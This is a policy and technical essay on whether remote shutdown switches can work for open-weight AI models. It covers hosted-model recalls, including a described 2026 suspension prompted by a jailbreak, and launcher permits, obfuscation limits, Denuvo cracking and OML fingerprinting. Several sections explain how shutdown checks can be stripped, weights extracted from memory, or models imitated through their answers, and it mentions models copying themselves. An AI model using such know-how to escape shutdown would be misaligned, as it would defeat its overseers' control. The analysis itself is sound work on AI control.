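# Kill switches for open-weight AI models: whether a remote shutdown can survive copying, and what follows for the rules on open release

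## What a shutdown requirement asks for, and what open release gives away

A kill switch for an AI model is a mechanism that lets someone other than the user stop the model from running. Legislators and researchers have asked for such switches since at least 2017, usually arguing that someone should still be able to stop a system that turns out to be dangerous. Whether this demand makes sense for a particular model depends mostly on where the model runs and who holds the file that contains it. A company can turn off a model that runs on its own machines, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, nothing in an ordinary copy connects that copy to the company.

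### Weights, derivatives and kinds of release

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is for practical purposes a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. To run the trained model, a process called inference, a program loads the weights into memory and uses them in a long series of calculations on the user's text. The weights are only data and cannot start on their own, contact a server or check a permission; the inference program would have to do all of that. Anyone who has the file, a suitable program and strong enough hardware can run the model.

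Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that training a large model cost about a hundred million dollars, while adapting a published one to a task such as trolling cost very little (*Senate Hearing 118-108*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, gave the example of a group that had built a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion expressly for making nonconsensual sexual material. Holders of the weights can also compress them, by storing each number with fewer bits, or merge them with another model's weights. Here, "derivative" means any copy of the weights, whether changed in one of these ways or left unchanged.

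A hosted model stays on machines that its provider controls, and users exchange text with it over a network without ever receiving the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Policy debates often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. It also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. A switch that users cannot remove conflicts with these freedoms, because use would depend on the developer's continuing permission and users could not modify the system to remove the switch. A law that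 required such a switch would therefore rule out open source in the strict sense, even if the engineering worked perfectly.

According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral offered a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through its own interface from 6 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, on 29 October. Until the weights were released, Mistral could have ended everyone's access by closing the interface. Now closing it would affect only the customers who use Mistral's servers. (The published weights are not quite those of the preview, because Mistral trained the model for three more weeks in between, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.) The licence lets holders train the model further and use it commercially, but offering it to others as a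 service requires a separate agreement, so Large 4 is open-weight but not open source. Mistral concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier and says it has adapted the safeguards accordingly. If the safeguards prove too weak, Mistral can publish a better version, but it cannot remove the old one from the computers that already have it.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the same contrast at the 2023 hearing. A developer that deploys a model itself can monitor how people use it, alter the model and revoke a user's access, but after an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells hosted access, but the technical description is accurate. Amodei thought the risks of the open models released by then were relatively limited, and he was concerned about models two or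 three years on. He allowed that developers might find ways to release weights with guardrails that are harder to get around, but called this a much harder problem than guarding a hosted model. He proposed that the committee challenge the advocates of open release to solve it.

### From a button on a robot to a duty to terminate

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February, asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots. Kill switches appear in an annex, in a model "licence for designers" under which designers should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. This is one line of guidance in a charter that the Commission should take into account, next to a code of conduct that is expressly voluntary. It is much weaker than the press coverage implied. Five weeks before the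 full Parliament voted, a news report headlined *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) had presented the switches as an example of urgently needed EU rules.

Parliament also had physical robots in mind. Its definition of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support", and the annex names no remote operator. "Opt-out" suggests a person who stands near the machine and wants it to stop. The idea is sound for such a machine, because the robot is in one place and the button travels with it. Parliament also wanted the Commission to look into a Union-wide register of advanced robots, so that an authority could know which ones exist. A file of weights has no fixed location or serial number, and new copies appear in no register. The annex does address later changes by owners, in a companion licence that forbids users to turn a robot into a weapon, but it offers no means of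 enforcement.

The following year, a civil-society coalition called The Public Voice included a duty to terminate in its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The last of the twelve principles, the "Termination Obligation", requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In the explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice calls this the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system and defines institutions as the entities that develop and deploy such systems. The Guidelines do not mention a mechanism. This is a problem even for hosted systems, because the duty begins when control has failed, and the institution can then comply only if it has kept a way to stop the system that does not depend on that control.

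Whether the duty covers open release also depends on whose loss of control the wording refers to. In a September 2018 draft, kept on the website of EPIC, an American privacy organisation, the duty applied if the institution "will lose control of the system". Read literally, that describes every open release, since a developer gives up its own control when it publishes the weights. The final version refers to human control in general. A downloaded copy that somebody is using, for good or ill, is still under human control, though not the developer's, so publication alone would not trigger the duty. The drafters probably did not have downloadable models in mind in either version.

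Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed making the principle a product requirement. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted for the July 2023 hearing, asks that providers include a "demonstrably effective" mechanism for shutting a system down, and that they activate it on certain events, such as the system copying itself to other machines. The mechanism must also stop "any copies or derived active artefacts created by that system". Speaking to the senators, Russell asked for "a kill switch" that providers would have to use on any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. No one in the room objected. Blumenthal likened the switch to what Microsoft had called "safety brakes", and Amodei agreed that developers need some way to recall or modify a model when the tests that cleared it turn out to have been wrong.

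Near the end of the same statement, Russell writes that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible". Earlier, he says the proliferation of open-source language models is a reason to legislate quickly, because it will make enforcement increasingly difficult. It is hard to see how a provider could stop every copy of a program if nobody can police its spread.

Some of the conflict goes away on a closer reading. Russell's clause covers copies "created by that system", which fits a program that replicates itself better than a person who downloads a file and passes it on. His remark about policing concerns bad actors who deliberately deploy unsafe systems, a danger he says none of his listed approaches addresses, whereas the termination duty applies to providers who obey the law. Open release undoes this division, because a law-abiding developer can publish weights that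 a bad actor then obtains unchanged. Excluding the copies that people make does not solve the problem, because the duty still covers the system itself, which runs on strangers' machines once the weights are public. Russell suggests moving the check into the hardware, so that computers run only software that carries proof of its safety or an authorised signature.

A harsher resolution follows from Russell's view that a provider must show that its system meets the safety criteria before deploying it. He adds, "If that's not possible, so be it." On those terms, if nobody can build a working switch for downloadable weights, a termination duty becomes a ban on publishing them. Russell does not say this about open models in his statement. Bengio came closer at the hearing. When Blumenthal asked how to address the misuse of published models, Bengio said one immediate fix was to avoid releasing more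 large pretrained models, and that governments could act on this because so few companies could train them.

A kill switch is one way to recall a model, which means taking it out of use after release, including the copies that others hold. Russell also asked for recalls of systems that break the rules. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered from consumer cases that many owners ignored product recalls. A car owner who ignores a recall keeps one faulty car, but anyone can make more copies from a model that its owner keeps after a recall.

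### How quickly copies multiply

Mistral (2026) gives the size of Large 4 as 1.05 trillion parameters, which for this purpose is the number of weights. Only 52 billion of them are active at each step of inference. That lowers the amount of calculation, but the file has to contain them all. If each weight takes 4 bits, the size is

1.05 × 10¹² weights × 4 bits = 4.2 × 10¹² bits = 525 gigabytes,

which fits on a single ordinary solid-state drive. Four bits is a realistic figure: next to the full weights Mistral published a compressed version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, notes. (The real file is somewhat larger, because the format stores scaling factors as well.) A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 10⁹ bits each second, so the transfer takes 4,200 seconds, or 70 minutes. At 16 bits per weight the file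 grows to 2.1 terabytes and the transfer to 4 hours and 40 minutes.

Each finished copy can then serve as the source of others. If every holder sends the file to one new machine at a time over such a line, the number of copies doubles every 70 minutes, and one copy becomes 2ⁿ after *n* rounds. Ten rounds take 11 hours and 40 minutes and give 1,024 copies. Twenty rounds take a little over 23 hours and give about a million. This is not a forecast, because most people who download a model never pass it on, and demand for a file of this size runs out long before a million. But copies can also spread faster than this, because a large repository serves many downloaders at once, and peer-to-peer software lets a machine share the parts it already has before its own copy is complete. Because a round takes only 70 minutes, a developer that discovers a serious fault the morning after release and starts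 a recall at once is already dealing with copies of copies, and it has no list of who holds them.

Running Large 4 is much harder than copying it. News.at reports that all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors, which puts the model well beyond a home computer. Far fewer machines can therefore run it than can store it, and those machines are easier to find. This limits misuse, but less than it seems to, because someone who cannot run the file today can keep it until suitable hardware gets cheaper, or rent the hardware for an afternoon.

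### Four conditions for a switch that nobody can remove

For a shutdown requirement to mean the same thing for open weights as for a hosted model, the switch has to work remotely, on machines whose owners may not want it to. Such a switch must meet four conditions.

1. The signal reaches every running copy. That includes copies on machines with no internet connection, and copies that someone loads from a disk long after the order went out. The signal need not be a message. If a copy needs fresh permission every week, withholding the permission has the same effect as an order to stop.

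2. Only the authorised party can send it. If a stranger can trigger the switch, the switch is itself a weapon against everyone who relies on the model. The authorised party may be the developer or a government, but either way it has to prove its identity to copies it has never seen, and the secret it uses for this cannot sit inside the copy, where the holder could read it.

3. The holder of the copy cannot remove the mechanism. The holder owns the machine, can inspect and change the files on it, and has no deadline. Hardly any mechanism is unremovable in an absolute sense, so the practical measure is tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights one holds.

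4. Derivatives inherit it. Fine-tuning changes the numbers, compression rounds them, and merging mixes them with numbers from a model that may never have had a switch. People do these things every day for ordinary reasons, so a mechanism can disappear without anyone having tried to disable it.

The conditions conflict. Each additional channel for sending a shutdown order to a copy gives someone another way to try to forge one. A copy that stops unless it receives fresh permission will stop even on a disconnected machine, but it will also stop for honest users when the developer's server fails or the developer goes bankrupt. Russell's word "demonstrably" adds another difficulty. The provider of a hosted model can rehearse a shutdown and watch the result, but the developer of an open-weight model can rehearse one only on copies it knows about, which are mostly held by people who would have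 cooperated anyway.

A switch that meets the conditions for careless or law-abiding holders but fails against determined ones still has some value. Most holders are not determined, and many will want the shutdown to work if the fault harms them. The switch is much less useful against misuse, because the first person to remove it can publish the modified model, and anyone else can then get a copy in 70 minutes.

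## How shutdown works when the developer hosts the model

When a customer's program sends text to a hosted model, it includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The company's server checks the key, screens the text, passes it to the inference program and sends back the output. The company can interrupt this sequence at any point without changing the weights.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how a developer that hosts its model could respond if the model turns out to be dangerous after release. The paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, borrows its framework from how security teams respond to computer break-ins and covers only models whose access the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models, so they recommend that developers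 keep control of access and look for other ways to get the benefits of open release, such as outside research on a model's risks. They thought it unclear at the time whether the law could require such control for high-risk models, and wanted policymakers to explore the question.

### From one key to the whole model

Revoking a key or suspending an account is the smallest step. An automatic rule or a member of staff marks the key as invalid, and the server refuses the next request that carries it. This works well against a single customer whom the developer has identified, but less well against people who use the model through somebody else's product, because all their requests arrive under the product's key. The developer must then either cut off every user of the product or let the abuse continue. O'Brien and colleagues note that telling such users apart may require identity checks and data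 from the businesses in between. A developer that cannot tell which accounts are dangerous can limit service to customers on an approved list.

A company can also limit what the model does without cutting off anyone's access. It can filter out text that looks like malware, switch off web browsing and other tools, stop customers from fine-tuning the model on its servers, or reduce the amount of text the model can take in at once. Filters have to run automatically because a dangerous answer may do its damage as soon as the user has it. Throttling, which caps the number of requests in a given time, is cruder. It helps against misuse that depends on volume, such as mass disinformation, but does little to stop someone who needs only one good answer.

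Engineers can return to an earlier version of a model by routing incoming requests to the older weights. This is quick if the older model is still running on enough machines, but it only helps if that model lacks the fault. When nobody knows whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues would withdraw the earlier versions too, as part of what they call full market removal, in which the company stops inference for all customers. Beyond that, they list cutting the power to part of a data centre and destroying the model. A company that only stops inference still has the weights and can bring the model back, so stopping is an easier decision to make on incomplete evidence.

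Who makes these decisions, and how fast, depends on what the company has planned beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security team on duty around the clock that refers serious cases to the company's head of information security. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests between 1 and 2 a.m. An automatic limit on the share of bad answers cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m. the team has concluded that somebody is hacking the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader orders a full shutdown on the authority of a written plan. The automatic limit was triggered first, but the hijacking continued among the essential users until people noticed what the strange answers had in common and shut the model down. A limit that is too sensitive will sometimes take a model offline unnecessarily.

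### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A hosted switch got a full-scale test in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, then found a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to the government, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

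Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an administration official who said that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. On either account, the models stayed up until a formal order arrived, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

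The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, based on export-control law. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, under threat of civil and criminal penalties (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). Lutnick saw an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, Reuters reported (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, iTnews). The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, because the government treats giving them access to a model as a "deemed export" (Fortune, 2026).

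Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking by location, as OpenAI had once done with Italy, would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the shutdown as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

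The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. It received its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern and an error at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order reached Anthropic. This is one account, and others may have lost access earlier or later, but it agrees with Axios' estimate of about 10 p.m. Willison's access ended within about a minute, and Anthropic presumably spent most of the preceding hours reading the order, deciding what it required and preparing the cut-off. The error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, an older model.

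Other companies also had to act. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the announcement in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records that Notion, which sells workplace software, had disabled Fable in its product by 11:04 p.m. Eastern and moved its customers' automated agents to Opus 4.8.

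Service came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos, but his letter did not cover Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, about 19 days after the cut-off. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations while talks continued about the other partners. In return, 9to5Mac reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases. The suspension thus gave the government some influence over models Anthropic had not yet released.

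The technical fix was much narrower than the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. This combines two of the graded steps, restricting a capability and returning to an older model, but applies them one request at a time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

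People still dispute whether the danger justified a shutdown. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but if its comparison is right, the order took two products off the market while the capability that caused the alarm remained available in other models.

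### How the hosted switch scores on the four conditions

The design does best on the third condition, that the holder of a copy cannot remove the mechanism. Customers of a hosted model have no copy, so they have nothing to remove it from. A banned customer can open another account under a false name, but that does not help once the company has stopped inference for everyone. The fourth condition, that derivatives inherit the switch, is nearly as easy to meet. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the company's own service, the new version stays on the company's servers, so the company can withdraw it along with the original if it keeps a record of which versions exist. The exception is model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to build an imitation that does not depend on the company's servers.

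The June case gives a mixed result on the second condition, that only the authorised party can send the signal. The government could not operate the switch itself, so it had to write to Anthropic and threaten penalties, and staff at the companies then carried out the shutdown. This makes an order hard to forge, since a stranger would have to break into the company's systems or fool people who can call the Commerce Department to check. It protects less well against a hasty order from the real authority. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Users abroad had no say, and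 Semafor found European officials frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

The first condition, that the signal reaches every running copy, holds only on machines that the developer or a cooperative partner controls. AWS had good reason to cooperate in June because its parent company had raised the alarm. For partners with less reason, O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require anyone who has the weights to carry out the developer's shutdown decisions, and an up-to-date record of who hosts the model and where. The developer can stop a copy installed on a customer's own premises only if the customer obeys or something in the software or hardware enforces the order, and the order may not arrive at a site with no outside connection. For shutdown purposes, such a copy resembles an open-weight model with one known holder.

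If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has no control over the copy. O'Brien and colleagues say the same of a model that copies itself to other machines without permission. Russell had this case in mind when he asked for a switch that covers such copies. The developer can still shut down its own service, but this mainly affects paying customers and doesn't stop the thief from using the copy. A hosted model is therefore easier to recall than an open one only as long as its weights stay under the developer's control.

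### Late shutdowns and the services that depend on a model

Even a switch that reaches every copy cannot take back what a model has already produced. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen and circulates it. Closing the account or shutting down the model may prevent another such case, but the design would still be in circulation. Detection can easily come late, because a patient attacker can spread suspicious requests over weeks so that no single one stands out. Anthropic had required 30-day retention of customer data from Fable, partly to investigate jailbreaks, but this helps with a slow attack only if the relevant requests fall within that period. Fable had been public for three days when the order came, so if the jailbreak had been as serious as the government feared, anyone else who had found it could have used it during that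 time.

An open model can also force a developer to shut down a hosted one. In another invented case, O'Brien and colleagues describe a powerful model whose weights leak. People use it to write attacks that defeat the filters on a competitor's hosted model faster than the competitor can repair them. Nobody can recall the leaked model, so the competitor takes its own model offline. It cuts off even trusted customers, because the attackers might hack their accounts.

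Shutting a model down completely harms everyone who has built something on it, and the harm is greater the longer the model has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate more once a model is part of many services, some of them in areas where an interruption could be fatal. Customers may also leave for a competitor that takes fewer precautions. They say contracts should allow the developer to restrict a model, and critical users should have an older model, ordinary software or human staff ready to take over. Notion got through June fairly easily because Opus 4.8 was still running and could do the same kind of work. If the fault had been in every model Anthropic offered, Notion would have needed a second supplier or a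 product that works without AI.

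## Shutdown code in the software around the weights

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, their requests don't pass through a company's server. The simplest way to add a kill switch is to ship the weights with a program that contacts the developer's server before loading them. Sellers of commercial software have long protected their products this way.

### A permit from the developer's server

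Suppose a developer publishes a model together with a launcher, a program that loads the weights and runs inference, and the launcher has to renew its permission every seven days. A normal run goes like this:

1. The user starts the launcher. It computes a hash of the weights file, which is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and picks a random number.
2. The launcher sends both to the developer's server, which looks up the hash on a list of permitted models.
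3. The server returns a permit containing the hash, the random number and an expiry date seven days ahead. It signs the permit with a private key that never leaves the developer's machines.
4. The launcher checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the random number is the one it just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old permit. Then it loads the weights. Until the permit expires, it only compares the date with the computer's clock.

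Suppose the developer finds a dangerous fault on a Monday and marks the model as withdrawn. A user whose launcher fetched a week-long permit on Sunday can keep running the model until the following Sunday. The launcher then requests a new permit, the server refuses, and the launcher clears the weights from memory and displays an explanation. The developer could shorten the delay by issuing one-hour permits, but then every user would need a connection every hour. A fixed expiry date in the launcher needs no server, but the developer has to choose the date before knowing whether anything is wrong with the model.

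In theory, the shutdown order reaches every copy and is hard to forge, but someone who took the server offline for a week would stop every copy without forging an order.

Derivatives are harder to check because a fine-tuned or compressed model has a new hash, which the server has no record of. If the server refuses unknown hashes, nobody can run a modified model without registering it first, which defeats much of the purpose of open release. If it accepts them, anyone can get a withdrawn model accepted again by changing a single weight.

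### Why the user can do without the launcher

The switch is in the launcher, and a user can run the weights without it. Any program that can read the file format and carry out the model's calculations will work, and several independent groups usually write such programs for a popular model. Most of these programs are open source, so even if their developers agreed to include the shutdown check, a user could delete it and rebuild the program. The user also controls the clock and the network connection, which the check may rely on.

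Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, a proposal for keeping downloadable models under their owner's control, write this kind of check as a formula:

M′(x, p) = M(x) if Verify(h(x), p) is true, and ⊥ otherwise.

Here x is the user's input, h(x) a short digest of it, p the permit and ⊥ a refusal. M is the original model, which the formula contains unchanged. Someone who can read the program can find where it branches and remove the test, leaving M, a step Cheng and colleagues call trivial.

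A developer could encrypt the weights so that only its own launcher can open them. But an ordinary launcher has to decrypt them into memory before it can calculate with them, and the owner of the machine can read the memory. (Some chips can keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, which is a different design.)

Most users could not do any of this, but they can download the result from somebody who has. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, uses "darknet" for the networks and technologies through which people share digital content, including the copying of CDs and DVDs and the sharing of keys and passwords. The strength of a software lock therefore depends on the most skilled person who wants to open it. That person may mean no harm and only want to run the model on a laptop without a connection.

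### Hiding the check inside the program

The developer might try to hide the check from attackers through obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program into another that does the same thing but that nobody can understand. Ideally, the result is a "virtual black box", meaning that someone who holds the program can learn only what they could learn by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. A perfectly obfuscated model would be as opaque on the user's own disk as a hosted model is on the company's servers, and the user could not separate the check from the rest.

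In 2001 a group of cryptographers proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the full version of the proof. It relies mainly on the fact that a person who has a program can use the program itself as an input, while a person with only a connection to it cannot.

Two programs, C and D, contain the same two secret random strings, α and β, each *k* bits long. C outputs β when its input is α, and zeros for any other input. D takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has the code of both programs, even in obfuscated form, can feed C to D and get 1. If C were replaced by a dummy that always outputs zeros, D would output 0. But someone who can only send queries to the two programs has practically no chance of telling C from the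 dummy, because they would have to guess a secret, and a guess at α succeeds with probability 1 in 2ᵏ. The code therefore reveals something that queries do not, however it is obfuscated.

Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one and make it leak much more. Anyone with a working version of such a program can quickly recover its whole source code. The result still holds if the obfuscated program occasionally makes errors and, under widely believed assumptions, for quite simple kinds of circuit.

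This result doesn't prove that nobody can hide the check in a language model. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", since they built it to be impossible to obfuscate, and they leave open whether narrower kinds of useful programs can be protected. Wichs and Zirdelis show that some can. In *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, they achieve the virtual black box for programs that compute something from the input and compare the result with a secret value. Password checks and simple licence checks have this form. But hiding the check alone doesn't help much, because the model behind it still has to run unobfuscated.

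The 2001 paper also proposed a more modest goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation or iO. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a program scrambled with iO came from. This hides differences between equivalent programs, but the scrambled program may still reveal other information. In a later essay, *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, Barak recalls that the group had no idea at the time whether iO was achievable or useful. A candidate construction followed in 2013, and iO turned out to be enough for many of the applications people had wanted from the stronger notion. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed that iO exists for all programs of reasonable size if four assumptions about hard mathematical problems are true.

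Cheng and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for a class of models, and permits are unforgeable, then a shutdown lock exists that an efficient attacker can neither remove nor fool with a false permit. The difficulty is the amount of computation iO needs. When Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) implemented a simplified obfuscator, they had to drop part of its protection to keep it feasible and optimise it heavily to get beyond toy problems. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a more efficient scheme but still opens by calling iO "far from practical". The roadmap of their project, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits as a focus for 2026 and puts its own completion at 10 per cent. The 64 bits probably refer to the length of the program's input, in which case a one-page prompt to a language model is hundreds of times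 longer.

The calculation inside the model is the larger obstacle. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion weights to produce each word or part of a word, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, which comes to about 10¹¹ operations. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) wanted to obfuscate the circuits of a digital signature scheme, which are far smaller. With the best available method, the size of the obfuscated circuit grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the original, but they found even this overhead too large and published their design without obfuscation. Nobody is close to obfuscating a language model's calculation, so legislators shouldn't count on it.

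### Twelve years of Denuvo

Companies that sell software cannot wait for a proof of security, so they use obfuscation that is merely laborious to undo. The best-known recent example is Denuvo, which protects PC games and first appeared in 2014 with the football game *FIFA 15*. It resembles the launcher described above. It ties a copy to particular hardware, limits activations and requires periodic contact with Denuvo's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Denuvo can also scatter its checks through thousands of places in a game's code, which a model developer cannot do with a file of weights because it contains no code.

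For about a decade this worked fairly well. Someone with moderate skills could defeat the older checks for an original CD in an afternoon, as Tom's Hardware notes, but removing Denuvo from one game could take months. Publishers paid for that delay because they make most of their sales soon after release.

In 2026 the delay largely disappeared. Earlier crackers had to find and remove the checks in each game separately. A newer method leaves the game mostly intact and runs a layer of software beneath Windows that feeds the checks false information. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that *Resident Evil Requiem* leaked within hours of its official release and that other games leaked on their first day. Soon afterwards, Maruccia reported in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that people could crack or bypass every known protected PC game except some virtual-reality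 titles. The claim comes from the piracy scene's own lists, so it may somewhat overstate the pirates' success. To use the bypass, people must also switch off important security features on their computers.

Irdeto, the company that owns Denuvo, promised a technical countermeasure and also went to court. In September 2026 it sued a cracker known as Voices38 over cracks for 26 games (VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026)). Ten days after that report, Sobiraj (2026) wrote in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, had announced it was giving up, after Irdeto sought a court order to identify Voices38. The lawsuit seems to have frightened off people whom the software could not stop. It may well reduce the supply of new cracks, but it cannot delete the cracked games people already have.

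A game publisher may be satisfied if a lock holds for a few weeks, but a shutdown switch for an AI model has to work on the day someone needs it, which may be a year after release. By then anyone who wanted an unlocked copy will have had time to make one. People might put less effort into breaking a lock on a model like Large 4, because millions want free games and far fewer have the hardware to run such a model, but one capable group would be enough. Denuvo's collapse also concerns games that run entirely on the player's machine. A game whose matches take place on the publisher's servers is closer to a hosted model, and the publisher can still shut it down.

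Much of the burden of activation checks falls on paying customers, because stricter checks most affect people who have not removed them. Tom's Hardware warns that many single-player games could stop working if the activation servers ever disappear. One reported response to the new bypasses is a compulsory online check every 14 days for some titles, but HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* attributes this to an account on X, so it is uncertain.

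### Models that need the owner's permission

Cheng and colleagues want to improve on copy protection. Under their proposal, OML ("Open-access, Monetizable, and Loyal"), anyone may download a model and run it locally, but every query needs the owner's permission. In a companion paper, *Training AI to be Loyal*, Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) apply the same idea to models that a community owns, and call the combination of open access and control a "seeming impossibility".

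In the ideal version, the user computes a digest of the prompt and sends it to the owner, who returns a permit valid only for that prompt. Without a permit, the model's output is poor or useless, so the owner can cut off a particular customer by refusing permits, or shut the model down by issuing no more to anyone. Because a digest need not reveal the prompt, users can keep their data private, which Cheng and colleagues present as an advantage for hospitals and banks. But an owner who sees only the digest cannot tell a harmless question from a dangerous one, and would need some other way to enforce a rule about content.

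"Open" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. Cheng and colleagues compare the protected model to compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works. People often download open weights to study or fine-tune them, and a lock strong enough to hide the weights would hinder both.

Permission for each query still leaves a leak, because every permitted answer teaches the user something about the model. Cheng and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, an attacker can build an imitation with an average squared error of at most ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ, after collecting about

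N ≈ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where d measures the complexity of the class of models and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers needed. For a large model d is enormous, so the limit may be generous, but it applies to all the answers that cooperating customers can pool. An owner who wants to prevent imitation has to ration answers, which is awkward for anyone trying to run a popular model. With unlimited answers and unlimited computing power, an attacker always succeeds.

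One way to build such a lock today is ordinary obfuscation, whose security is unproven. It adds almost no computation, but Cheng and colleagues rate its resistance to a holder who can inspect everything as low. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is much safer. The user runs the encrypted model and gets an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt. This method makes the calculation about 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days. Cheng and colleagues consider it infeasible for full-scale language models. They also discuss protected hardware, and combinations of methods that give the strongest protection to a small essential part of the model.

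OML 1.0, the version actually built, detects unauthorised use afterwards instead of preventing it. It relies on fingerprints, which are secret pairs of a question and an unusual answer. The owner fine-tunes the model to give the paired answer to each secret question, then publishes the weights. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, deposits money as collateral and promises to report every query. Inspectors pose as ordinary customers and send some of the secret questions. If the model gives the paired answer and the owner has no record of permitting that query, the company has broken its licence and loses its deposit.

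If a company leaves a fraction α of its queries unreported, the chance that n independent tests catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

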